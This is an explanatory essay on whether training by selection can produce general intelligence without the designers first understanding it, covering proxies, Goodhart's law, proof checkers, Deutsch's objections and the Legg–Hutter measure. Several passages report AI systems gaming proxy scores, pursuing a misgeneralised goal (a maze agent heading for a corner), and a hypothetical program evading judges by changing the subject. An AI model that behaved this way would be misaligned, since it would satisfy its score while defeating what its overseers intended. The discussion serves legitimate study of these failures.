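# Circularity in specifying training environments that select for general intelligence

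## How training by selection works

Nobody knows how to directly program general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to learn and solve a wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike any the machine trained on. Designers therefore set up a process that tries many candidate programs, or many small changes to one program, and keeps whatever scores better. Someone has to choose the score and build the environment in which the candidates earn it. The circularity problem is the worry that only a person who already understands general intelligence could do this well, so the process would need the very knowledge the designers hoped to do without.

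### A maze

Suppose a designer wants a program that gets out of a maze. The program, or *candidate*, is a table of the chances of stepping north, south, east and west from each square. The maze is the *training environment*, which means the world a candidate acts in and the tasks and feedback it receives there. The *score* is a number the designer gives each attempt, such as minus one for every step before the exit, with a limit of 200 steps.

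Training starts with a hundred candidates whose tables are random. Most wander until time runs out and score −200, but a few happen to find the exit and score about −170. The training process discards the rest, copies those few with small random changes to their tables, runs the copies through the maze, and repeats. After enough rounds, the surviving candidates walk almost directly to the exit. Keeping or strengthening whatever scores better is called *selection*.

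The designer wrote the score without writing down the route or needing to know it. Small differences in the score matter a good deal. If it had been one point for reaching the exit, with no time limit and no penalty for steps, a candidate that wandered for an hour would have scored the same as one that walked straight out, and selection would not have favoured the second.

A search can be much faster if it keeps partial successes. The biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a combination lock with 23 letter wheels that opens on the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, and Arthur (2026) calculates the waiting times in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. A person who spins every wheel at random once a second should expect to wait about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected wait is at most L/p spins, where L is the number of wheels and p is the chance that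 a spin puts the right letter on a given wheel. For this lock, that limit is 23 × 26 = 598 spins, or about ten minutes.

However, the lock can keep the right letters in place only because somebody set the phrase beforehand. Arthur adds that neither he nor Dawkins thinks natural selection searches for a fixed target. But designers usually do have a target, so their position resembles the lock. Selection is very fast when the score registers partial success, but somebody has to know enough to write that score, which is easy when the target is a line of Shakespeare.

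### Evolution, reinforcement learning and next-word prediction

Three kinds of training come up often in arguments about general intelligence. They come from different research traditions, and researchers in each tradition have their own terms for the same parts.

| Process | Candidate | Training environment | Name of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in a computer | A digital genome, for instance the settings of a robot's controller | A simulated world | Fitness (higher is better) |
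| Reinforcement learning | An agent's rule for choosing actions | A game, a maze, a set of problems | Reward (higher is better) |
| Next-word prediction | A language model | A large body of text | Loss (lower is better) |

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). A computer can supply all three by copying a data structure, altering it at random and choosing which copies to copy again. In engineering work, the researcher makes this choice using a fitness function written to reflect the goal. For a walking robot, the function might measure the distance covered before the robot falls over. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where people decide which animals to mate. Natural selection, by contrast, has no explicit fitness function and no target; organisms compete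 for limited resources, and some leave descendants. Researchers can run that kind of evolution in a computer too, but mostly to study evolution and seldom to get a particular product.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a number after each action, and training makes the actions that led to a high total more likely. The maze example also works here, with one agent improving over many attempts instead of a hundred agents competing.

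Next-word prediction looks the least like selection. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes large language models as "trained by learning to guess the next word". The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss.

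### The landscape picture

All three traditions picture search in the same way. If a candidate has only two adjustable numbers, each possible setting is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is its score. Loss fits the same picture when turned upside down, since, as Arthur notes, a fitness function is just a loss with its sign reversed. A real network has far more than two dimensions, but the picture still works well enough. No one can see the whole landscape, so training moves across it in small steps, using local measurements along the way.

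The simplest evolutionary search makes a random change and keeps it if the score improves. Gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, calculates which direction improves the score fastest and steps that way. Arthur raises a fair objection to his own view, that only the first method counts as selection because only its variation is random. He replies that breeders also bias variation.

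A harder reason for treating the two together comes from Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They took a single network, mutated all its parameters by small random amounts, and applied a rule that accepts improvements and accepts changes for the worse with a lower probability. In the limit of small mutations, they proved, the network's parameters x move on average as

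dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U

where U is the loss, ∇U its slope, σ the size of the mutations and β a measure of how strictly the rule rejects bad ones. This is gradient descent, with βσ²/2 as the size of the step. Any single run adds random noise on top. The proof applies to supervised learning and reinforcement learning alike, but it does not stretch to more elaborate evolutionary schemes, such as populations of networks that communicate or networks that change their wiring.

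The methods are also interchangeable on some large practical tasks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary method to tune language models with up to eight billion parameters that had already been trained on text. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every parameter of each copy, scored the copies, and shifted the original by an average of the noise patterns, weighted by score. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must build a target such as 950 from given numbers such as 100, 50, 6 and 3. A three-billion-parameter model went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run on the same model reached 32.5%. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the same line of work as competitive with reinforcement learning, which is probably the safer reading.

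The ranking of the two methods hardly matters for the circularity problem, because both optimize a reward function that someone has to write first. The terminology is also loose. Qiu and colleagues call the number assigned to each copy a reward, while *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), which uses the same family of methods, calls it a fitness score.

A search that moves in small steps can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a point from which no small step improves the score even though a higher score exists elsewhere. A word game that Arthur borrows from Lewis Carroll can serve as an example. The player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, and every stage must be a real word: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. If each word is scored by the number of positions at which its letter matches TAIL, the scores are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. The step from TEAL to TELL gains nothing,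 so if rare words are excluded, a search that requires a gain at every step stops at TEAL, three moves from TAIL. If the intermediate stages can be any string of letters, the search can correct one position at a time and gain at every step. Whether a search gets stuck therefore depends on which steps are available to it as well as on the score.

### Untrained cases and stand-ins

A designer cannot tell from a high training score how a candidate will perform elsewhere. If the candidates see only one maze, selection may settle on a fixed route, such as "east four, north two, east again", which solves that maze but not a different one. *Generalisation* is how well performance carries over to cases outside training, and it is usually what people care about. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) distinguishes the expected error on new examples from the error on past training examples. Designers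 cannot compute the expected error on new examples exactly, because they don't have all the future cases, so they estimate it from the cases they have.

The usual remedy for memorisation is to vary the environment, for example by training on thousands of random mazes, so that a memorised route no longer earns a high score. But designers can vary one feature and leave another fixed without noticing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same score throughout training, so nothing in the score distinguished them.

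*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five block at the top right, and found a more mixed result. In some new mazes the network headed for the corner, and in others for the cheese. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes well, so its navigation skill generalised more reliably than its choice of destination.

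In those mazes the corner stood in for the cheese by accident. Designers also use stand-ins on purpose, because they often can't directly measure the property they want. A *proxy* is something measurable that they score instead, as a school scores exam answers instead of understanding. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A student with a strong enough reason to do well in the exam may cheat, which raises the mark without improving understanding. Lehman and colleagues gathered 32 anecdotes about surprises in digital evolution, and one of their four categories consists of fitness functions that rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended.

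In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers performance on the true reward. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, gave each a true reward and a series of proxies increasingly distant from it, and optimised the proxies harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the true reward ended up below its earlier peak. The effect is therefore common in such worlds but far from inevitable, and a designer with an imperfect score will not necessarily fail. It would be rash to apply the 19.3% figure to large models, since these were toy problems with randomly drawn rewards.

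Karwowski and colleagues could measure the damage because they had written the true reward themselves, but general intelligence has no agreed definition to compare a proxy with. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) survey existing definitions in *Unsocial Intelligence* and find them incompatible. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work; a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee; another well-known framework leaves out physical tasks altogether. The working definition given at the start, a wide range of tasks including unfamiliar ones, is enough to say what people are arguing about but too loose to serve as a score.

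### Why select for intelligence at all

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) argues for finding intelligence by trying candidates and scoring them. Most of the field, as Clune saw it, was instead trying to build intelligence by what he called the manual approach, in which researchers first discover the parts that intelligence requires and then some group works out how to fit them together. He listed nearly sixty possible parts, including attention mechanisms, planning algorithms and several kinds of memory, and called the list very partial. The combinations he cited had joined perhaps six to thirteen. Parts interact in ways that are hard to predict, and small teams that publish a few papers a year are badly placed to assemble dozens of them.

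Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), a process that starts simple and learns as much as possible of what the manual approach would design by hand, including the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and its training environments. One argument for it came from the history of machine learning. Programmers first tried to write computer vision systems by hand. Then they designed visual features by hand and let an algorithm learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let training produce the whole system, which worked better. The other argument was that selection had already produced the human mind through Darwinian evolution, a very simple process, though Clune conceded that this took an unfathomable amount of computation. He thought the AI-GA path was more likely to arrive first, though he was highly uncertain, and he wanted people to pursue both paths.

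Clune drew this contrast before large language models became the centre of the field. They don't fit neatly into either of his two paths, because engineers design the network by hand but most of what it can do comes from training. Later events have not contradicted his narrower claim that people will probably never know how to program a generally intelligent agent directly. Clune recognised that if the agent's abilities have to come from training, someone must find the right training environments and the right order in which to present them, and he doubted that people could do that by hand either.

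## The argument that the target must be understood first

Stated as an argument, the circularity problem has three premises and a conclusion.

- Premise 1: Selection reliably produces general intelligence only if the designers have aimed its score at general intelligence.
- Premise 2: The designers can aim a score at general intelligence only if they understand general intelligence.
- Premise 3: The designers do not understand general intelligence.
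- Conclusion: Selection will not reliably produce general intelligence for these designers.

The argument is valid. If the designers do not understand general intelligence, they cannot aim the score at it, and if they cannot aim the score at it, selection will not reliably produce it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore say which of the three premises is false.

The word "aimed" must mean the same thing throughout. If it meant in Premise 1 only that higher scores go with more general intelligence, but in Premise 2 that somebody chose the score for that reason, the argument would fail, because a designer could find a suitable score by accident. So a score counts as aimed here only if the designers had good reason to think that higher scores go with more general intelligence. This makes Premise 1 a stronger claim than it first looks, since it now implies that designers can't rely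 on finding a suitable score by accident.

The word "reliably" allows for accidental success. Suppose one environment in a hundred would lead to general intelligence and a designer picks environments at random. Over 300 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only one environment in a million would work, the chance falls to about 0.03%. Nobody knows the real proportion. Darwinian evolution, Clune's example, is a single known success, which is weak evidence about how often such processes succeed. A designer who relied on luck would still need some knowledge of the target to tell which runs had worked.

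### Recognising, measuring and building

How much knowledge Premise 2 requires depends on what "understand" means. It could mean being able to recognise whether something has general intelligence, to measure how close it comes to having it, or to build something that has it. People can recognise something without being able to measure or build it.

Someone who learned the rules of chess this morning can confirm a checkmate by seeing that the king is under attack and that no legal move ends the attack, but may still lose every game for a year. Long before modern machine learning, programmers of chess programs had to know what winning was, but they didn't have to be able to play as well as their programs. The physicist David Deutsch points out in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that the goal of chess programs has stayed the same since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, and that all the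 improvement has come from better ways of searching for moves that lead to it.

So if "understand" means "know how to build", Premise 2 is false. If it were true, selection would be pointless, since people who already knew how to build a general intelligence would have little reason to search for one.

If "understand" means "recognise", Premise 2 is hard to deny. A designer who couldn't recognise even clear cases of general intelligence would have no reason to think that any score measured it. But on this reading Premise 3 is probably false. People seem able to recognise general intelligence in each other, although they disagree about borderline cases. Even Deutsch, who is very pessimistic about testing for it, agrees with Turing that we will know an artificial general intelligence (AGI) when we see one.

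The argument is most convincing on the remaining reading, that designers must be able to measure progress toward the target. Selection has to compare candidates that are all still far from general intelligence, so designers need a way to grade partial success, and they plausibly lack one. The incompatible definitions of general intelligence described earlier would rank candidates differently. For example, a program that can do an accountant's job but can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would score well on OpenAI's definition and fail Wozniak's coffee test.

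| "Understand" means | Premise 2 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise general intelligence | Plausible | Probably false |
| Measure nearness to it | Plausible, with possible exceptions | Plausible |
| Know how to build it | False | True |

Being able to recognise success is sometimes enough to measure which of two programs is better. For example, a designer who can recognise checkmate but has no theory of good play can have two weak programs play each other a hundred times. If one gives mate in 60 games and the other in 40, the first is probably better. This works because even terrible players sometimes reach checkmate by accident, so differences show up from the first round.

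A judge who could recognise general intelligence perfectly would still reject two random programs every time without learning which was closer, so selection would have nothing to start from. To select for general intelligence the way chess selects for chess skill, a designer would need a contest in which weak candidates already differ and winning keeps requiring more general intelligence as they improve. Choosing that contest seems much like the original problem, although it might be easier.

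Plato posed an older version of the puzzle in the *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how he can search for virtue without knowing what it is, and how he would know that he had found it. Much of the puzzle disappears if people can recognise something they cannot produce, as when someone cannot recall a name but knows it at once on hearing it. A designer who can recognise general intelligence still has a problem, because recognising that a candidate lacks it seldom shows how close the candidate came.

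### The definition, path and coverage problems

A designer who sets out to measure general intelligence can fail in several ways, and solving one problem does not solve the others.

The *definition problem* is not knowing what to score. Clune declines to define general intelligence beyond saying that it roughly means AI as smart as humans or smarter, and he describes the debate as "well-trodden without resolution". That is reasonable in a paper that argues for a research programme, but a definition this rough can't be used to rank two candidates that are each good at what the other is bad at until someone decides how much each ability counts.

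The *path problem* is that a score can rate the finished product correctly and still give no usable guidance on how to reach it from the start. In the combination lock example, one lock opens only on the complete phrase, while another opens on the same phrase but also holds correct letters in place. Only the second gives the person turning the wheels any guidance, because it responds to partial successes.

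Scoring candidates one if they are as capable as a person and zero otherwise would behave like the first lock. The obvious fix is to give partial credit, but it is hard to know what deserves it. Deutsch considers a project in which a program converses with human judges over the Internet and gradually becomes an AGI. He objects that this assumes that the longer a judge is unsure whether the program is a person, the closer the program is to being one, and that there is no reason to expect this. A program might keep the judge guessing by changing the subject whenever a question got difficult. Some scores are *deceptive*, meaning that improving them leads to a dead end.

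A designer who has a clear definition and a score that rises smoothly still faces the *coverage problem*. A score on trained tasks may be weak evidence of performance on untrained ones. This is especially awkward for general intelligence, because performance on unfamiliar tasks is part of what the term means. An invented example with two trained tasks, A and B, and one untrained task, C, shows the problem.

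| Candidate | Task A (trained) | Task B (trained) | Training score | Task C (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The memoriser has stored the answers to tasks A and B, while the learner works out each task afresh and makes a few mistakes. The learner averages 0.87 over all three tasks and the memoriser 0.70, so the learner is the better choice for someone who wants general intelligence. But selection favours the higher training score, which is the memoriser's.

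The designer could hold C back and use it to choose between the two. This works once, but if the designer keeps choosing candidates by their results on C, then C becomes part of the score, and selection can fit it just as it can fit A and B.

The usual remedy, more varied training, works better, and a little algebra shows how much variety it takes. Say that a memoriser has room to store the answers to k tasks, scoring 1.0 on those and 0.1 on the rest. If there are n trained tasks, and n is at least k, its average is

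0.1 + 0.9k/n

The learner still averages 0.9. The memoriser averages less than that when n is greater than 1.125k, so a memoriser that can store 1,000 tasks scores lower than the learner once there are 1,126. A designer can supply that much variety without a theory of intelligence.

This counts against the circularity problem, but it has limits. Large neural networks can store a great deal, so k may be enormous. The calculation also depends on the learner learning in a way that carries over to later tasks. The agent that ran to the corner instead of the cheese had trained on many different mazes, but the cheese was in the corner in all of them. A thousand tasks can also share a feature that the designer hasn't noticed. To be confident that the tasks cover enough, the designer has to know which differences between them matter, and for general intelligence that may be a large part of what nobody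 knows.

### Deutsch's stronger claim

The three premises allow that somebody may one day learn enough to write the score. Deutsch thinks nobody can write it, however much they learn, because an AGI has no specifiable functionality. By this he means there is "no fixed, testable criterion" for what counts as a successful output for a given input.

Most programs do have such a criterion. A programmer writing a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter can list that 0 should give 32 and 100 should give 212, then test any candidate program against the list. In *Creative blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch argued that the ability that sets human brains apart cannot be specified in this way. Suppose someone wants a program that produces new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. The programmer could list acceptable explanations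 and test whether the program outputs one of them. But the programmer would have to create those explanations to write the list, so none of them would be new.

This is the circularity problem in its purest form. The argument seems right about lists, but it may not hold for every kind of specification.

Deutsch's later chapter adds an argument about disobedience. In his view, an AGI can learn to win at chess, but it can also decline to play, or abandon a winning position because another continuation is more interesting. He imagines disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with a test at the end of term and extra credit for pupils who don't turn up. A pupil who stays away to earn the credit is doing what the school wants. Similarly, if a score rewards refusals, selection will produce programs that refuse because refusing raises their score, so they will be as obedient as before.

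How much this matters depends on whether disobedience is part of the target. A program could have general intelligence in the working sense and never refuse anything. Deutsch would deny that it was thinking, because he defines thinking to include choosing one's own goals. People who accept his definition should take the school example seriously. For everyone else, the example shows that one valued trait is hard to score directly.

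The argument also does not rule out that a trait might arise without anyone scoring it. Deutsch himself holds that human thinking evolved because it helped to preserve culture, and that the benefits of innovation exerted little or no selection pressure. If so, the ability to innovate emerged from selection for something else. This is in tension with his conclusion that designers will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He could fairly answer that natural selection is not a designer with a test, and that one lucky outcome does not show designers how to reproduce it.

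Deutsch also denies that recognising success will help anyone to achieve it. He is right about guidance, which is the path problem again, because a judge who rejects every early candidate provides no direction. But the claim goes too far if it means that recognition has no use at all. In the example with 300 random environments, a 1% chance of success was enough for a workable method because a success could be recognised when it occurred.

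### Checking an answer without having it

The best reply to the dark matter list is that a specification can be a *checker* rather than a list. A checker is a procedure that tests whether an answer is right without containing the answer. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both larger than one, whose product is 8,051. A person trying the prime numbers in order would need 23 divisions to find that 83 works. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. Someone who knows what multiplication is could write the checker without knowing either factor.

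Mathematical proofs have the same property on a far larger scale. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. If a person states a conjecture in Lean, the computer can determine whether a proposed proof establishes it, even if nobody has proved it before.

Several recent results show that this works for problems people care about. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that remained unsolved. He wanted problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them.

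Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, proving one conjecture and disproving the other with a counterexample. The other four models solved none. The disproof is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that a specification must contain its answer, because the people who wrote the checker didn't know whether the conjecture was true.

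Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page, describes the checking procedure. A program called Comparator compiles the trusted statement of the conjecture and the untrusted submission, each in isolation. It accepts the submission only if the proof establishes exactly the same statement or its negation, uses only permitted axioms, and can be replayed step by step by Lean's core program. The procedure does not depend on how the model found its proof.

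A checker also makes unreliable solvers more useful. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the problems, two of them in only one attempt out of three. Without a checker, somebody would have had to read three long arguments for each of those two problems and work out which, if any, was sound. However, reaching all five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, and most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each.

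Later results have been much stronger. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. On 20 November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still lists the problem as open because peer review takes much longer than checking a proof by computer.

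So Deutsch's argument from the list does not apply to everything new, because people can specify what would count as an acceptable new proof without having the proof. This also counts against Premise 2 on the building reading, and it involves harder problems than checkmate.

Building a checker still requires understanding. Lean relies on a precise account of what a proof is, which took mathematicians a very long time to work out. Because Lean's developers had that account, they did not need to know the particular proofs it would check. Scoring general intelligence in the same way would require a comparably precise account of general intelligence, which, according to Premise 3, no one has.

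Writing the formal statement also requires understanding. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. A small version of the definition problem therefore arises even in mathematics, the field where definitions are best. For the Erdős problems, 50 of the statements came from an existing library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the others, and Bloom reviewed them. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different. According to Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements match the informal claims. If those readers were wrong, Lean would have certified a correct proof of something else.

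A correct solution is also not necessarily new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted it. A proof checker would have accepted all of those solutions if someone had written them in Lean. Epoch AI deals with this by using only problems that were open in August 2026 and comparing that date with each model's training cutoff. This is in effect a second check, and it depends on human knowledge of the literature.

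Checkers of this kind do little to solve the path problem. In Epoch AI's fixed-budget run, five models made 340 attempts, and only two attempts ended with a verified proof. A training process that scored models only on those problems would have given zero to almost every attempt, including some that may have come close. A designer can sensibly start with easier theorems and work upwards, but then has to choose the theorems and hope that skill at proving them extends to other tasks.

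### Why explanations are harder to check

Deutsch's answer is that proofs are the wrong example. He is concerned with *explanatory knowledge*, meaning accounts of why things happen. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that there is "no criterion of truth, nor of probable truth", especially for explanations. He thinks the objectives of a search for understanding are themselves ideas, which people invent and keep revising during the search. A thinking program would therefore have to be free to change its objective, which it could not do if a designer had fixed the objective beforehand.

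The history of astronomy gives him some support. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. His contemporaries objected that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth moved, and nobody could see a shift. Aristarchus was right, but the shift was too small to see at the time. Astronomers first measured it in 1838, according to the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* episode. A score that penalized theories for failed predictions would have counted against Aristarchus's theory for some two thousand years.

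Predictions can provide a partial check on theories, which is a better reply to the argument than Deutsch's list example allows for. A computer can compare a proposed theory of dark matter with measurements of how fast galaxies rotate, and whoever writes the comparison doesn't need to know the correct theory. But this check isn't enough to select good theories, because many theories can fit the same measurements, and a bad theory can usually fit them a little better if its author adds another adjustable number. Scientists choose among the theories that fit by judging which one explains more, and nobody has written that judgement down as a procedure.

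Physics also has questions that examiners can mark easily. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected real but unpublished findings, the sort of problem that takes a leading specialist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. That is impressive evidence of skill on problems that no model could have memorised from the Internet. But the examiners could mark its answers because they already had the correct ones. This supports Deutsch's argument, since for these problems the score did contain the answer, as in the dark matter example.

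Deutsch's point about explanations therefore seems largely right, at least for deep theories with few decisive tests. How much it matters for the circularity problem is less clear. A large share of the tasks that people would include under general intelligence can be checked in some way, such as by testing whether a program runs, whether a bridge design holds its load in simulation, or whether a player wins a game. A designer could train on those tasks and leave explanations out of the score. Whether the ability to explain would still appear depends on what the training tasks cover, and this is an empirical question that neither Deutsch's argument nor the results in mathematics settles.

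### The quantum gravity test

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked Deutsch a version of this question. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* and Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, which relays a Business Insider report, both date the exchange to 24 September 2025. The Telecom Live article places Altman at the headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin, with Deutsch joining live from Oxford.

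Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes Altman asking about a hypothetical future model, GPT-8, that "figured out quantum gravity". Quantum gravity would be a theory that reconciles Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics, which physicists have sought for about a century. Altman added that the model would also have to explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*.

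In 2019 he expected that any testing in the process of creating an AGI risked being counterproductive. In 2025 he conceded that a particular outcome, visible from outside, would persuade him that the process had succeeded. Since GPT-8 would presumably be trained in the same kind of way as earlier GPT models, he seems to have granted that training against testable objectives could conceivably produce a general intelligence. But he could agree that the outcome would be convincing and still expect it never to happen.

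Altman's test is a way to recognise general intelligence in a finished system. It requires physicists to judge a theory and provides no grade for a model that is halfway there, so Deutsch conceded nothing about scoring. The condition about the model's reasons matters most to Deutsch, who says that we know people to be general intelligences "by telling their story" and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. A model that solved quantum gravity because a user asked it to would satisfy only half of the test.

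Fourteen months later, on 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page preprint that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. VentureBeat reports that he worked with GPT-6 Astra across roughly 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. This does not meet Altman's condition, because it was a physicist's project carried out with a model's help, but it showed how hard it would be to recognise success.

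In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) argues that the paper does not come close to establishing such a theory. Oppenheim, a physicist, says that Lean can verify the recent results in mathematics but that physics has nothing like it. He had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this type of theory and compare the paper with each. They found 21, of which the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, got past six by assumption and left seven unmentioned. He has not verified every detail of the agents' work, and he develops a rival theory, so his verdict isn't conclusive.

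Oppenheim also suggests some checks that any candidate theory should pass. It should derive the entropy of a black hole by counting the hole's microscopic states, respect the central symmetry of Einstein's theory, and reduce to Einstein's theory in the limit where quantum effects vanish. Physicists wrote these requirements before they had a theory that met them, so in that respect the requirements resemble a checker. This weakens the claim that nobody can say anything in advance about an acceptable new explanation. But a theory might pass all three checks and still be wrong, and applying them takes an expert. The preprint's abstract reports a calculation of black-hole entropy, and it took an expert, Oppenheim, to establish that the calculation counts no microscopic states.

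## Formal definitions of intelligence used as a score

Some researchers would deny Premise 3. They think people understand intelligence well enough to define it precisely, and a designer could then use the definition as the score. Legg and Hutter made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They begin by conceding that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", which is nearly Premise 3. They then collect experts' definitions and condense them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

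### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter use the set-up of reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives an observation with each reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show no heads, one head or two heads, and wins a dollar for a right guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess. Nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, because it can learn which actions earn reward, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

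The *value* V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1, so every value lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter make the "wide range" as wide as they can by including every such environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so a plain average is impossible and some environments must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an intelligence test question is "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?", the correct answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but it gives 58 for the fifth, which an examiner would mark wrong. If simple environments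 carry more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will tend to score better.

Simplicity needs a measure as well. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)), and the agent's universal intelligence is

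Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments.

The formula fits the working sense of general intelligence quite well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple agent that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds would score higher still, since it could learn patterns such as alternating between "up" and "down" to earn reward.

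### How much depends on the reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program. This hardly matters for many purposes, but the weights are powers of two, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

The choice of machine can affect a ranking. In an invented example, three environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on one machine and 3, 2 and 1 bits on another.

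| Environment | Value for agent A | Value for agent B | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, agent A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.4375. On the second, A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.70. Selection would keep A with the first machine and B with the second, although neither agent's behavior changes.

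Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own reference machine. If the test uses a different machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score nearly 1. For any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

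The proof about AIXI uses an environment in which one choice of first action brings zero reward forever and any other brings the maximum forever. Under a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, an agent that avoids the bad action scores above 0.999, and an agent that takes it scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. AIXI therefore scores below 0.001 if the environment is built so that the bad action is the one AIXI takes first.

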